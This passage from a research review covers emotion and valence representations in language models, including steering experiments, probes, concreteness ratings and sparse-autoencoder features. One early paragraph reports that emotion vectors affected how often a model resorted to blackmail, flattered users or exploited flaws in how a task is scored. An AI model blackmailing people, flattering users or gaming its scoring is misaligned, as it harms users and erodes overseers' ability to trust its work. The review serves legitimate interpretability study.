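To see whether the vectors affect behaviour, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote a list of 64 activities, from "be trusted with something important to someone" to helping a fraudster take elderly people's savings. They had the model choose between every pair of activities, in both orders, and converted the 4,032 choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. Activities that activated the *blissful* vector tended to score higher (r = 0.71), and those that activated the *hostile* vector tended to score lower (r = −0.74).

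They then steered the model by adding an emotion vector, half as long as a typical activation, to the activations at the words for half of the activities. The *blissful* vector raised the steered activities' scores by 212 points on average, and the *hostile* vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that won 50% of its comparisons with another would instead win 77% with *blissful* or 15% with *hostile*.

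They repeated this with 35 vectors in all, steering with each at the same relative strength. The better a vector had predicted the choices without steering, the more it changed them with steering (r = 0.85). Because the relative strength was constant, a general disturbance of the activations can't explain why some emotions raised the scores and others lowered them. This is strong evidence that the directions influence the model's choices, but it is less clear what the steering changes. Because it acts on the words for the activity, it may make the activity itself seem more pleasant, which would change the meaning of the text rather than anything like a mood.

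The researchers also report that emotion vectors influence how often the model resorts to blackmail, flatters users or exploits flaws in how a task is scored. They use the term "functional emotions" for behaviour that is modelled on that of people influenced by an emotion and is driven by internal representations of emotion concepts. They stress that this does not imply subjective experience, and that the mechanisms may be quite different from those in people. Representing sadness helps a model predict text about sad people whether or not the model feels anything, and none of these experiments measures feeling.

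### The same method in two open models

Outside researchers can't inspect the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, so van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (*Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, 2026) rebuilt the method for two smaller models that anyone can download, Gemma-4-E4B (42 layers) and Apertus-8B (32 layers).

Each model wrote nine stories for each of the same 171 emotions, without naming the emotion, and 40 neutral texts for the control. Each model then read both its own stories and the other's. This makes it possible to tell properties of a model from properties of the stories. The table shows the highest correlation between the first principal component and human valence ratings in any layer:

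| Model | Stories by Gemma | Stories by Apertus |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Apertus-8B | 0.76 | 0.72 |

All four correlations are close to the 0.81 for Claude, so the arrangement by valence is not peculiar to Anthropic's training.

The correlation is high at very different layers in the two models. In Apertus, it is near zero through the first half of the layers, then rises quickly and exceeds 0.60 by layer 21. In Gemma, it peaks early, at layer 16 with Gemma's own stories. With the stories by Apertus, the correlation in Gemma drops to near zero by layer 18 and recovers only to about 0.2 in the last layers.

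Van der Ben and colleagues infer that Gemma's activations preserve valence information despite the drop. They also compared the arrangement of the emotion vectors between layers, using a measure that is 1 if two arrangements are the same. In Gemma, this measure was at least 0.73 for every pair of layers.

Principal component analysis can produce a sudden drop in the first component's correlation with valence even when the emotions differ in valence as much as before. Suppose the emotion vectors have a variance of 4 along a valence direction and 3 along an unrelated one. The first component is then valence. If the variance along the unrelated direction rises to 5 in a later layer while the valence variance stays at 4, the unrelated direction becomes the first component, and the correlation with valence falls to 0. The opposite depth profiles therefore show where emotions vary more along valence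 than along any other direction. Researchers would have to train a probe at every layer to find where valence is linearly recoverable.

Arousal replicated less well. The second component correlated with arousal ratings at 0.66 in Claude. With stories written by Gemma, the correlation was at most 0.45 in Apertus and 0.41 in Gemma, and with stories written by Apertus it was only 0.17 and 0.21. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest that Gemma's stories may contain more cues to arousal. The small number of stories could also have lowered the correlations. An average over nine stories contains about 11.5 times as much random variation as one over 1,200 (the square root of 1,200/9), which would obscure arousal first because it was the weaker of the two patterns in Claude.

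This study did not include steering, so it replicates the organisation of the vectors but not their effects on behaviour.

### Good news, bad news and depth

*Negative Before Positive* (Venkatesh, 2026) concludes that models process pleasant and unpleasant events at different depths. Venkatesh measured the valence of short first-person messages, a form of passage sentiment, in instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B.

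The messages come in 100 sets of three, on academic, career and personal matters. In one set, the writer has just been accepted into a PhD programme in one message, has just been rejected in another, and has received an email about the programme in the third. The neutral message is the baseline for both the good and the bad news, so the topic stays constant.

To locate the processing, Venkatesh used activation patching. He ran the model on the neutral message, replaced its activations at one layer with those from the good or bad news, and let the model continue. He measured the effect on the next word with the score

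score = mean log P(positive words) − mean log P(negative words)

where the positive words include *congratulations* and *glad*. For good news, the layer with the largest effect lay at 53–66% of the model's depth. For bad news, it was at 14–27%. Venkatesh suggests that words like *rejected* may be so distinctive that a model needs little context to recognise bad news.

The early peak for bad news could instead be an artefact of how Venkatesh picked the top layer. He defines it as the layer with the maximum change in score and doesn't mention taking absolute values. If he didn't take them, the ranking would be reversed for bad news, which lowers the score. For example, if patching an early, a middle and a late layer changes the score by −1, −4 and −6, the maximum is −1, and the early layer comes out on top because its effect is the smallest.

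It also matters which tokens' activations he replaced. Replacing all of them at one layer makes everything from that layer on identical to the run with the good or bad news, so the effect would be the same whichever layer he chose. Only replacing activations at selected tokens can show which layers matter, and the result may depend on the tokens selected.

The choice of negative words is another weakness. *Okay*, *noted*, *fine*, *ordinary* and *received* are mostly neutral, and only *sorry* is a typical response to bad news. Venkatesh tried two other lists, with words like *sadly* and *failed*. Good news still raised the average score and bad news still lowered it, but this check covered the models' outputs, not their layers.

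Steering supports the conclusion for good news but not for bad news. Adding the difference between good-news and neutral activations to unrelated neutral messages shifted 92% to 100% of them towards positive words. The corresponding direction for bad news, taken from the layers where bad news supposedly peaks, had weak effects in the Qwen models and strong effects opposite to those expected in Llama.

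The study does show that the models respond to valence and not just to the topic, although the difference in depth remains doubtful. In 69% to 85% of the sets, depending on the model, good news raised the score and bad news lowered it. Venkatesh compares these rates with a chance level of 50%. But if a model responded only to the topic, good and bad news would shift its score in the same direction and the rate would be 0%, so the evidence against that explanation is stronger than he claims.

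### A V-shaped map of emotions

If emotions vary mainly in valence and arousal, activations for different emotions might form a recognisable shape. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, looked for such a shape in Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, and later in LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct. They used Reddit comments that people had sorted into 27 emotions and a neutral category, so they studied the emotion a passage expresses.

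They asked each model to name the emotion in a comment and averaged the activations over all tokens. They then trained a logistic probe to distinguish each pair of emotions and used its accuracy as the distance between them. For example, if a probe could tell joy from anger 95% of the time but joy from love only 70% of the time, joy would be closer to love than to anger. Finally, they used multidimensional scaling to place the emotions on a map that matches these distances as closely as possible.

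The maps were V-shaped, with neutral comments at the point, pleasant emotions along one arm and unpleasant ones along the other. Human ratings form a similar shape because very pleasant and very unpleasant words both tend to be arousing.

To test the resemblance, Choi and Weber rotated and scaled each map to fit human valence and arousal ratings for 17 of the categories, then compared the fit with that of 2,000 maps with shuffled labels. The fit was significantly better than chance in 36 of 42 layers in Gemma, 17 of 32 in Mistral and 34 of 80 in LLaMA. The results from different layers are not independent, because neighbouring layers share most of their residual stream.

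A V shape also implies that the arrangement isn't entirely flat, because the shortest route from joy to anger through similar emotions is longer than the straight line between them. For the middle 80% of pairs, the ratio of the two distances ranged from 1.00 to 1.80 in Gemma and from 0.80 to 1.42 in Mistral. Choi and Weber conclude that the space is modestly curved but that linear methods approximate it well. Their main findings also held when they used cosine distances instead of probes.

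The comments in this analysis were probably unusually clear, because Choi and Weber kept only those that the model classified correctly, which was 19.4% for Gemma, 13.7% for Mistral and 21.3% for LLaMA. The emotions may overlap more in the comments they left out. The prompt also asked for the emotion, so the activations may reflect the process of answering that question, just as Ghosh and Jiang's may reflect their question about concreteness.

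### From nine emotions to one valence direction

Radwan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG*, tried to capture the sentiment of a passage with a single direction. They wrote one short story for each of nine categories, such as anger, joy and a neutral state, and had a model paraphrase each story 50 times. They then averaged each category's activations at the last token in the second-to-last layer. Their valence axis is the first principal component of the nine averages.

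In Qwen3-4B, a valence axis derived from stories also separated film-review sentences labelled positive from those labelled negative, with an AUROC of 0.832. When the content words in the stories were replaced with invented ones, the AUROC fell to about 0.52, close to the roughly 0.51 for random directions. Sentence structure alone therefore doesn't produce the axis.

The axis also works on single words, correlating at about 0.74 to 0.78 with the labels in a list of positive and negative words. In a separate paper, *Nine Emotion Centroids*, however, Radwan (2026) built an axis for Llama-3-8B from only the nine category names, and it classified film reviews no better than chance. This doesn't show that words and passages have different valence directions, because nine words are very little data.

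Other results from Radwan and colleagues suggest that axes of this kind are not very specific. They used the same method for 20 other concepts, including fear, urgency and concreteness. On average, an axis separated stories about its own concept with an AUROC of 0.97, and stories about one of the other concepts with 0.83. Stories that differed in concreteness were among the easiest to separate with another concept's axis, with an average AUROC of 0.94. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers let either end of an axis count as the positive one. Still, a high score for a concept is weak evidence that an axis measures only that concept.

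### What remains when the direction is gone

Radwan and colleagues removed the valence axis from Qwen3-4B's activations and trained a new logistic probe on the result, a test missing from Ghosh and Jiang's work on concreteness. The AUROC fell only from 0.909 to 0.907. The drop was clearly larger than for 20 random directions, so the axis carries some information about sentiment, but a probe can do nearly as well without it.

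The axis is useful on its own, but removing it lowered the AUROC only slightly, to 0.907. If the axis had carried information independent of the rest of the activation, removing it would have lowered the AUROC to about 0.82, assuming that the scores are normally distributed with equal spread in both categories. Nearly all of the axis's information about sentiment is therefore also available in the rest of the activation.

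This doesn't mean the activations contain separate copies of valence. Suppose two numbers in an activation are each 1 higher on average in positive sentences, and otherwise vary independently. If the first number is removed, a new probe can still use the second. But removing the direction of the difference of means, (1,1), leaves only the first number minus the second, which has the same average in both categories, so a linear probe can't use it to tell them apart.

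The same holds for any number of dimensions. Once two categories have the same average activation, a logistic probe fits its training data best by giving every item the same probability. Removing one direction is therefore always enough to remove the linearly recoverable difference between positive and negative sentences in one dataset. The result for Qwen3-4B shows that the axis from nine emotions is not that direction for film reviews. Researchers could test whether valence in general is one direction by computing separate differences of means for reviews, stories and single words, and checking whether they point the same way.

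### Does the model use it?

A retrained probe can't show whether the model uses the axis. The later layers, which aren't retrained, might depend heavily on the axis and not use the redundant information, or they might not use the axis at all. The AUROC would be 0.907 in both cases.

Radwan came closer to testing use by removing the axis at every layer and token while the model ran. He then classified film reviews with a probe that he had trained on the intact model and did not retrain:

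| Model | Accuracy, intact | Accuracy, axis removed | Average change, random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 87.96% | 82.45% | −0.15 points |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 84.40% | 68.58% | −0.88 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.61% | 50.46% | −0.08 points |

These drops are much larger than the retrained probe's 0.002, but an old probe can fail even if the information is intact. Suppose it scores positive sentences 3 and negative ones 1, with a cutoff of 2. If removing the axis lowers every score by 2, all sentences fall below the cutoff. Accuracy on a balanced set drops to 50%, but the AUROC stays at 1. Reporting the AUROC as well would show how much of the drop comes from such a shift.

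Removing a random direction is also a weak control, because in a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the probe's weights and activations vary little along it. Activations probably vary much more along the first principal component of nine emotions. A fairer control would remove a different direction with equally large variation, such as one that separates topics.

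Above all, this experiment measures the accuracy of the probe, not of the model's own answers. The steering results are closer to the model's behaviour, and they don't match the table. In Llama and Mistral models, Radwan found that adding more of the axis made the generated text more positive, with rank correlations of up to 0.45. In Qwen and Gemma models, the correlations were below 0.05 in absolute value, although Qwen3-8B had by far the largest drop in probe accuracy.

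Venkatesh shifted the next-word predictions of two Qwen2.5 models with his good-news direction, so models in the Qwen family can be steered. The axis from nine emotions may be the wrong direction for changing what these models write. To test directly whether a model uses the axis, researchers could remove it while the model judges whether reviews are positive, and count how many of its answers change.

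## Emotive and physical adjectives compared

Nobody appears to have published a linear probe that separates emotive adjectives (*joyful*, *dreadful*) from physical ones (*round*, *heavy*) in a language model's activations. The emotion vectors in Claude don't provide this comparison, because they contrast each emotion with other emotions and not with physical properties. There is a classifier for a similar contrast, and indirect evidence from work on opposites, on the physical properties of things, and on how an adjective's activation changes with its noun. Judging by this work, a probe would probably separate the two categories quite well, but it is much less certain what the probe would be detecting.

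### A classifier for mental and physical adjectives

In *Recognition of Mental Adjectives in An Efficient and Automatic Style*, Yang (2023) trained a BERT model to classify adjectives from food reviews as mental or physical. Physical adjectives describe attributes such as colour, hardness and speed. Mental adjectives cover emotion, but also need, perception, reasoning, planning and personality, so the category is broader than "emotive".

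The best version needed only about 300 labelled words, because Yang chose new words to label from those the model was least sure about. On 100 test words, it reached an F1 score of 0.72 for mental adjectives and 0.87 for physical ones. F1 combines precision p (the share of words put in a category that belong there) with recall r (the share of the category's words that the model finds):

F1 = 2pr / (p + r)

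Calling every word physical would give a precision of 0.74, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.85, because 74 of the 100 test words were physical. The model's F1 of 0.87 for physical adjectives is barely better. Its F1 of 0.72 for mental adjectives is more impressive, because calling every word mental would give only 0.41.

These scores don't show that BERT's activations already contained the distinction. Yang fine-tuned the model, so training changed BERT's own weights, not just a probe's. The input was also all of an adjective's dictionary definitions joined together, rather than the adjective itself. The definition of *cold* mentions temperature, for example, and the model could have used such words to recognise physical adjectives.

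The labels are still of some use for a future probe. Two annotators disagreed on only 7 of the 100 test words, so people can apply a distinction like this fairly consistently. It also differs from the distinction between evaluative and neutral words. Yang found that 41.5% of the adjectives the model had classified as mental had neutral meanings according to SentiWordNet, a dictionary that scores word meanings as positive, negative or neutral.

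### Directions between opposites

Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, studied how evaluative and physical properties are related in a model's embedding matrix, the table of starting vectors for all tokens. They used 28 scales, such as kind–cruel, with ten pairs of antonyms for each. The direction for a scale is the average of the differences between antonyms, each scaled to length 1:

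d = (1/10) Σ (a⁺ − a⁻) / ‖a⁺ − a⁻‖

Here a⁺ and a⁻ are the starting vectors of the two antonyms in a pair. Some scales are evaluative, such as kind–cruel, good–bad and wise–foolish, and some are physical, such as fast–slow and colorful–blank. Others are harder to classify. Savory–bland describes a taste but also implies a judgement of it, and beautiful–ugly evaluates something people can see.

Kozlowski and colleagues computed the cosine between each direction and each of 301 words, then compared the results with ratings from a survey of 1,750 people in the United States. In three sizes of Gemma 3, the correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 depending on the rating scale, so the directions account for 9% to 49% of the variation in the ratings. Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models showed similar but somewhat weaker patterns.

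None of these directions separates emotive from physical adjectives. *Kind* and *cruel* are both emotive, so subtracting one from the other removes whatever emotive adjectives have in common. Suppose the first number in a vector is 1 for emotive words and 0 for physical ones, and the second measures pleasantness. If *kind* is (1, 1) and *cruel* is (1, −1), their difference is (0, 2), because the first numbers cancel out. To find a direction that separates the two categories, researchers would have to subtract the average vector of many physical adjectives from the average vector of many emotive ones.

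The antonym directions show that evaluative and physical scales overlap. Psychologists have long known that people tend to rate soft things as kind and strong things as big. In the model, many pairs of directions were almost perpendicular, with cosines below 0.05, but many others had cosines between 0.1 and 0.3. The overlaps resembled those in the survey. The cosine between two directions correlated at 0.76 with the correlation between people's ratings on the same two scales.

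Because of this overlap, three principal components captured 40% to 55% of the variation across the 28 scales, whereas any three would capture about 11% if the scales were unrelated. In the Gemma models, the first component was mostly good–bad. The second ran from *plain* and *slow* to *spicy*, *fiery* and *charming*, and the third combined fast–slow with excited–calm. At least the last two mix physical and emotive adjectives. There could still be a separate direction that distinguishes physical from emotive adjectives, which an analysis of differences between opposites isn't designed to find.

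The overlap also causes side effects when researchers move a word along one scale. Kozlowski and colleagues took a word's starting vector, added a direction scaled to 35% of that vector's length, and scaled the result back to the original length. They then asked the model which of two antonyms it associated more with the word. For example, moving *winter* towards *beautiful* made the model more likely to choose *kind* over *cruel*. The more closely two directions were aligned, the larger the side effect. For the most closely aligned pairs in the smallest Gemma model, it averaged 10 percentage points.

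Some of this is simple arithmetic, since if two directions have a cosine of 0.3, a push of 0.35 along one is also a push of 0.105 along the other. The experiment also shows that the model's answers change with these small shifts. Anyone who steers a model along an emotive–physical direction should therefore check whether the output also becomes more pleasant or unpleasant.

To remove the overlap, Kozlowski and colleagues applied whitening, a transformation that removes the correlations between the numbers in the vectors. The average correlation with human ratings then fell by about 20%. They conclude that the overlap is part of what the words mean to people rather than noise.

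All these directions come from starting vectors, so they don't show whether later layers keep the same arrangement. Moving *winter* shows that later layers respond to a change in the starting vector, but it doesn't show how the activations in those layers represent kindness or beauty.

### Physical properties of things

Research on deeper layers has looked at physical properties mainly through nouns. Derby, Miller and Devereux (2021), in *Representation and Pre-Activation of Lexical-Semantic Knowledge in Neural Language Models*, used lists of properties that people give for things, such as that an apple is round. They averaged GPT-2's activations for each noun over up to 500 sentences and trained a separate logistic probe for each property. They did this once with the activation at the noun and once with the activation just before it. These are the average F1 scores in the best layer:

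| Type of property | Example | Just before the noun | At the noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxonomic | is a fruit | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| Visual | is round | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Other perceptual | is loud | 0.38 | 0.44 |

The scores for physical properties are better than they look, because most properties apply to few nouns. For a property that 5% of the nouns have, answering "yes" every time would give an F1 of only 0.10. Still, the probes did better on categories, such as an apple being a fruit, than on physical properties, such as an apple being round.

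Before GPT-2 reads the noun, probes for physical properties at the preceding token already reach about 86% of their later score. Derby and colleagues interpret this as the model predicting which words may come next. Much of a probe's success on a property such as roundness could therefore come from the sentence around the noun. The same problem applies to adjectives, because ordinary sentences with *rancid* often mention butter or oil first. Studies that use natural text should therefore also test whether a probe can predict the adjective's category from the token before it.

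Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested sensory adjectives directly in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*. Their benchmark has 349 sets of three words, such as *small*, *little* and *big*. A model gets this set right if the cosine between *small* and *little* is higher than between *small* and *big*, so chance level is 50%. For language models, they took activations from the last layer and averaged them over three sentences.

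| Model | All adjectives | Visual | Other senses |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec (static vectors) | 67.6% | 65.0% | 71.3% |
| BERT | 72.2% | 70.4% | 74.7% |
| GPT-2 | 50.4% | 47.8% | 54.1% |
| Qwen-7B | 61.3% | 54.7% | 70.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 67.1% | 63.6% | 71.9% |

These low scores give little reason to expect a probe for emotive and physical adjectives to fail. *Small* and *big* are both physical and occur in similar sentences, so a model could distinguish them poorly and still place both far from *joyful*. The method may also underestimate the models, because a few very large values can dominate cosine similarities in the last layer, as Wolfe and Caliskan found in GPT-2.

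Most models did worse on visual adjectives than on adjectives for the other senses, and in Qwen-7B the gap was 16 percentage points. If a probe's physical adjectives are mostly about taste and smell, its score may not apply to visual ones like *round* and *square*. Yang and colleagues also found that spelling and word frequency easily influence the vectors, so adjective lists need the same matching as noun lists.

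Models' explicit ratings suggest a similar weakness. In a study by Chlapanis and colleagues, two Gemma 3 models' ratings of nouns agreed fairly well with people's on most dimensions, but agreement on sensory dimensions was far below the human ceiling. Physical meaning may therefore be harder for language models to represent than emotive meaning, at least in detail.

### How the noun changes the adjective

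The meaning of "skilled" depends on the noun it describes, since surgeons and carpenters have different skills, but "French" means the same thing for both. *Systematic polysemy in adjective-noun combination in contextual word embeddings* (Goodale and Mascarenhas) tests whether activations reflect this difference. It puts adjectives into pairs of sentences such as "Robert is a skilled surgeon" and "Robert is a skilled carpenter", then compares the adjective's final activations using cosine similarity.

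In all four encoder models tested, the representations of adjectives like *French* changed least from noun to noun. Adjectives like *tall*, whose standard depends on the noun, changed somewhat more, and adjectives like *good* and *skilled* changed considerably more. When only the person's name changed, the three kinds of adjective varied equally, so the result is not just due to some adjectives being more sensitive to any change in the sentence.

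They then trained a linear layer to predict an adjective's final activation, either from its starting vector alone or from the starting vectors of the adjective and the noun. The table shows how much the noun improved the prediction, measured as the cosine between the predicted and actual activation:

| Model | *French*, *bald* | *tall*, *happy* | *good*, *dreadful* |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilRoBERTa, trained on paraphrases | 0.045 | 0.060 | 0.093 |
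| BERT base | 0.004 | 0.017 | 0.024 |
| BERT large | −0.002 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| RoBERTa large | −0.004 | −0.005 | −0.004 |

Only the model trained to recognise paraphrases benefits substantially. The gain is small in BERT and absent in RoBERTa large. The activations of *good* clearly depend on the noun, but in most of these models a linear rule based on the two starting vectors captures little of that dependence.

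Goodale and Mascarenhas's grouping splits the emotive adjectives. It puts *happy*, *sad* and *nervous* in the same class as *tall* and *large*, and *dreadful*, *horrible* and *great* in the same class as *skilled*. On their evidence, words for feelings should vary with the noun about as much as words for size do, and words for evaluations should vary more. A probe might therefore work well on one kind of emotive adjective and not the other. Reporting separate scores for feelings and evaluations makes sense because an average over both would hide this difference.

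These results apply to encoders. Goodale and Mascarenhas expect decoders to combine adjectives and nouns differently, because the activation at *skilled* can't draw on a later noun. Information about the combination has to appear at a later token. In line with this, *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs* (2026) trained linear classifiers on activations that represent a whole question about an adjective and a noun. The classifiers predicted what follows logically from the combination better than chance, across models and layers.

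### Cold, bitter and warm

Some adjectives belong to both categories. *Cold* can describe a temperature or an unfriendly reply, *bitter* a taste or resentment, and *warm* a bath or a welcome. Yang labelled *cold* as physical because people use it more often for temperature. Each word has only one label, so a probe is marked wrong if it classifies *cold* in "a cold reply" as emotive.

The easiest solution for adjectives with both emotive and physical senses is to leave them out of the training set and use them as a test. A probe trained on clear cases should score *bitter* as more emotive when it describes a divorce than when it describes an almond. In a decoder, the noun has to come before the adjective to affect its activations, as in "The divorce was bitter".

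But the probe may then react to information from *divorce* and not to the sense of *bitter*, just as abstract neighbours can affect comparisons of literal and figurative nouns. A control adjective whose meaning hardly changes, such as *expensive*, would help. Researchers could compute

[s(*bitter* after *divorce*) − s(*bitter* after *almond*)] − [s(*expensive* after *divorce*) − s(*expensive* after *almond*)]

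where s is the probe's score. Suppose the score for *bitter* rises by 1.6 from almond to divorce. If the score for *expensive* rises by 1.5, almost the whole change comes from the noun. If it rises by only 0.2, the remaining 1.4 is good evidence that the activation reflects the sense of *bitter*. Many different nouns and control adjectives would be necessary, since one pair could be unusual.

### The narrow range of concreteness

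Concreteness norms cover thousands of adjectives, but their ratings vary much less for adjectives than for nouns. This is one problem with using the ratings in place of emotive and physical labels, and one of the reasons Ghosh and Jiang give for studying only nouns.

R² depends on this variation. If a probe's predictions have a typical error e, and the ratings have a standard deviation s, then

R² = 1 − e² / s²

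The last column of the table applies this formula to the statistics that Ghosh and Jiang report, with an error of 0.4 rating points for every part of speech:

| Part of speech | Words | Mean rating | Standard deviation | R² with an error of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 19,056 | 3.52 | 1.01 | 0.84 |
| Verbs | 5,369 | 2.92 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Adjectives | 6,112 | 2.49 | 0.51 | 0.38 |

The probe is equally accurate in all three cases, but its R² for adjectives is less than half its R² for nouns. The typical error in rating points would be a fairer basis for comparison, because the difference in R² could make models seem to encode the concreteness of adjectives poorly.

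Noise in the ratings also matters more for adjectives. If individual ratings of a word have a standard deviation of 1.2, as they do for *discussion*, the average of 25 ratings has a standard error of 0.24. This noise would make up about 6% of the variance in the noun ratings and 22% in the adjective ratings. A probe that recovered the true concreteness of every word could then reach an R² of only about 0.78 for adjectives, compared with 0.94 for nouns.

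Choosing only extreme words doesn't work well either. Ghosh and Jiang used cutoffs of 4 and 2 for nouns. If adjective ratings followed a normal distribution, only about ten of the 6,112 adjectives would reach 4, while about 1,000 would be at 2 or below. The real number at 4 or above may be somewhat higher, since *indigo* and *frozen* are both above 4, but researchers would still have to move the cutoffs closer together, which would make the comparison finer and harder.

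And even a perfect concreteness probe would group sound adjectives such as *noisy* with emotive ones such as *loving*.

### Crossing valence with sensory strength

A better test would choose adjectives by both pleasantness and sensory strength. The strongly sensory adjectives would include pleasant ones like *fragrant* and unpleasant ones like *rancid*, and the non-sensory adjectives would include *joyful* and *miserable*. Another group could contain physical adjectives with little emotional content, such as *square*. The published valence norms and Lynott and colleagues' sensory norms cover enough words to give each group more than a few examples. For sensory strength, researchers should use the highest rating among the five external senses and leave out interoception, because including it might make *miserable* count as sensory.

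Suppose a probe trained to separate emotive from physical adjectives gives emotive ones higher scores. What it actually detects determines the order of the five words:

| Adjective | Emotive or physical | Only pleasantness | Only emotional strength | Only concreteness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *joyful* | high | high | high | high |
| *miserable* | high | low | high | high |
| *fragrant* | low | high | high | low |
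| *rancid* | low | low | high | low |
| *square* | low | middle | low | low |

"Emotional strength" here means how far a word is from neutral, whether positive or negative. The probe measures only valence if it scores *fragrant* as high as *joyful* and *rancid* as low as *miserable*, and it measures emotional strength if it scores all four higher than *square*.

Sound adjectives can distinguish a probe for the two categories from one that detects only concreteness, which the five words can't do because the first and last columns are the same. A concreteness probe should give *noisy* about the same score as *loving*, while a probe for the categories should place it with *rancid*. If a neutral, non-sensory adjective such as *annual* scores as high as *joyful*, the probe is probably detecting the lack of a perceptible property rather than the presence of a feeling.

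Unbalanced word lists can make a valence probe look like a category probe. Suppose 80% of the emotive adjectives are pleasant and 20% unpleasant, while the physical ones are split evenly. A probe that detects only whether a word is pleasant separates the two categories with an AUROC of 0.65. If all the emotive adjectives are pleasant and all the physical ones neutral, a probe that ranks words by pleasantness has an AUROC of 1. If both categories have the same mix of pleasant and unpleasant words, that probe's AUROC is 0.5.

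Balanced lists don't show how much valence contributes to a score above 0.5. For that, researchers can compute two effects from the average scores of the four groups, named here after their examples:

category effect = ½[(*joyful* + *miserable*) − (*fragrant* + *rancid*)]

valence effect = ½[(*joyful* + *fragrant*) − (*miserable* + *rancid*)]

If the averages are 3 for *joyful*, 1 for *miserable*, 2 for *fragrant* and 0 for *rancid*, the category effect is 1 and the valence effect is 2. With one word per group, the emotive word would score higher in three of the four emotive-physical pairs, so the AUROC would be 0.75. The probe would seem to work fairly well, even though its scores depended twice as much on valence as on category.

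A stricter version would train the probe only on pleasant adjectives and test it only on unpleasant ones. If the emotive and physical words have the same average valence within each set, valence is of little help for telling them apart during training, and a probe that learned it anyway would do no better than chance on test words like *miserable* and *rancid*. With 100 emotive and 100 physical adjectives in the test, chance AUROCs would mostly fall between 0.42 and 0.58. An AUROC of 0.9 would rule out valence as the main explanation, and the scores for words like *noisy* would then show whether concreteness could still explain the result.

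## Which sparse features carry the categories

A linear probe can only find a category that researchers have chosen in advance. With a sparse autoencoder, they first break activations into thousands of features without using any labels, then check which features are active for concrete nouns, abstract nouns or emotion words. The sparse autoencoder experiments on noun concreteness are small and informal, and they are much weaker evidence than the probing results.

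### Rewriting an activation

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the activations from one layer of a language model. In the standard form, which Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, describe, an encoder E turns the activation h into a longer list of feature strengths f, and a decoder D turns f back into an approximation ĥ of the activation:

f = ReLU(Eh + b)

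ĥ = Df + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b and c are constants. Each column of D is one feature's direction, so ĥ is a sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength. The autoencoder that Kim and colleagues study turns the 3,584 numbers of a Gemma 2 9B activation into 16,384 features. Fewer than 1% of the features are typically active for any one input.

Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty for using features. In the version that *Position* (2025) gives, the penalty is proportional to the sum of the strengths:

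‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

Suppose each activation is a pair of numbers, and three features have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) is 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, which gives a penalty of 7λ. It is also 5 times the third direction, which gives a penalty of 5λ, so training favours using the third feature alone. If activations like (3, 4) mostly occur in text about rocks, the third feature will look like a rock feature, even though the training objective doesn't refer to rocks.

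There may be no single feature for "concrete noun". The category could be spread over separate features for rocks, blood and furniture. Kim and colleagues also mention feature absorption, in which a feature seems to track a concept but fails to activate in some arbitrary cases, where another feature activates instead.

### Jaccard overlap

To compare the features active for two texts, researchers often divide the number of features the texts share by the number active for at least one of them:

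J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If a prompt about limestone activates the features {rock, composition, definition, *is*} and one about immigration activates {law, debate, definition, *is*}, the prompts share two of the six distinct features, a Jaccard overlap of 0.33.

*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) provides some reference points for judging whether such a number is low. In Gemma 3 27B, averaged over all layers, the overlap is 0.63 between an English sentence and its English paraphrase, 0.39 between an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase, and 0.13 between an English sentence and an unrelated Russian one.

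A high overlap, like a low silhouette score, doesn't mean that a category is missing. If a pleasant and an unpleasant sentence each activate 100 features and share 99 of them, the overlap is 99/101 ≈ 0.98, but the two unshared features could still distinguish the two kinds of sentence.

### From GPT-2 to Gemma 3 270M

CharlesL, an independent researcher who writes on LessWrong, came across concreteness while testing whether GPT-2 represents politically controversial topics differently from other controversial ones. He wrote 20 prompts, such as "Socialism is" and "Cloning is", with five in each of four groups: politically controversial, morally controversial, neutral abstract and neutral concrete.

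The activations at the last token were too similar for their cosines to be informative. CharlesL then subtracted the prompts' average activation from each one (mean-centering), which removes what the prompts have in common. After that, the prompts seemed to fall into an abstract-social group and a concrete-physical group in the last layer, rather than being grouped by controversy.

Some grouping was bound to appear because mean-centred activations add up to zero, so some pairs must point in different directions whatever the prompts are about. Only the choice of which prompts ended up together is informative, and with five prompts per group, it is more a reason for a further experiment than a result.

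CharlesL next ran ten prompts per category through Gemma 3 270M, a very small model, and analyzed its activations with a sparse autoencoder of about 16,000 features. At layer 15, the overlap was 0.102 between abstract and concrete prompts, 0.083 between social and nonsocial prompts, and 0.28 to 0.29 for the positive/negative and animate/inanimate pairs. CharlesL concluded that the model separates abstract from concrete more clearly than it does some other opposites.

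The prompts may explain much of this. A typical abstract prompt was "A nuance of the debate over immigration policy is", and a typical concrete one was "One of the molecules that makes up limestone is". The features CharlesL found included ones for qualification and problems on the abstract side, and ones for composition and geology on the concrete side. Whatever noun comes next, the words *nuance* and *debate* could activate a qualification feature, and *molecules that makes up* could activate a composition feature.

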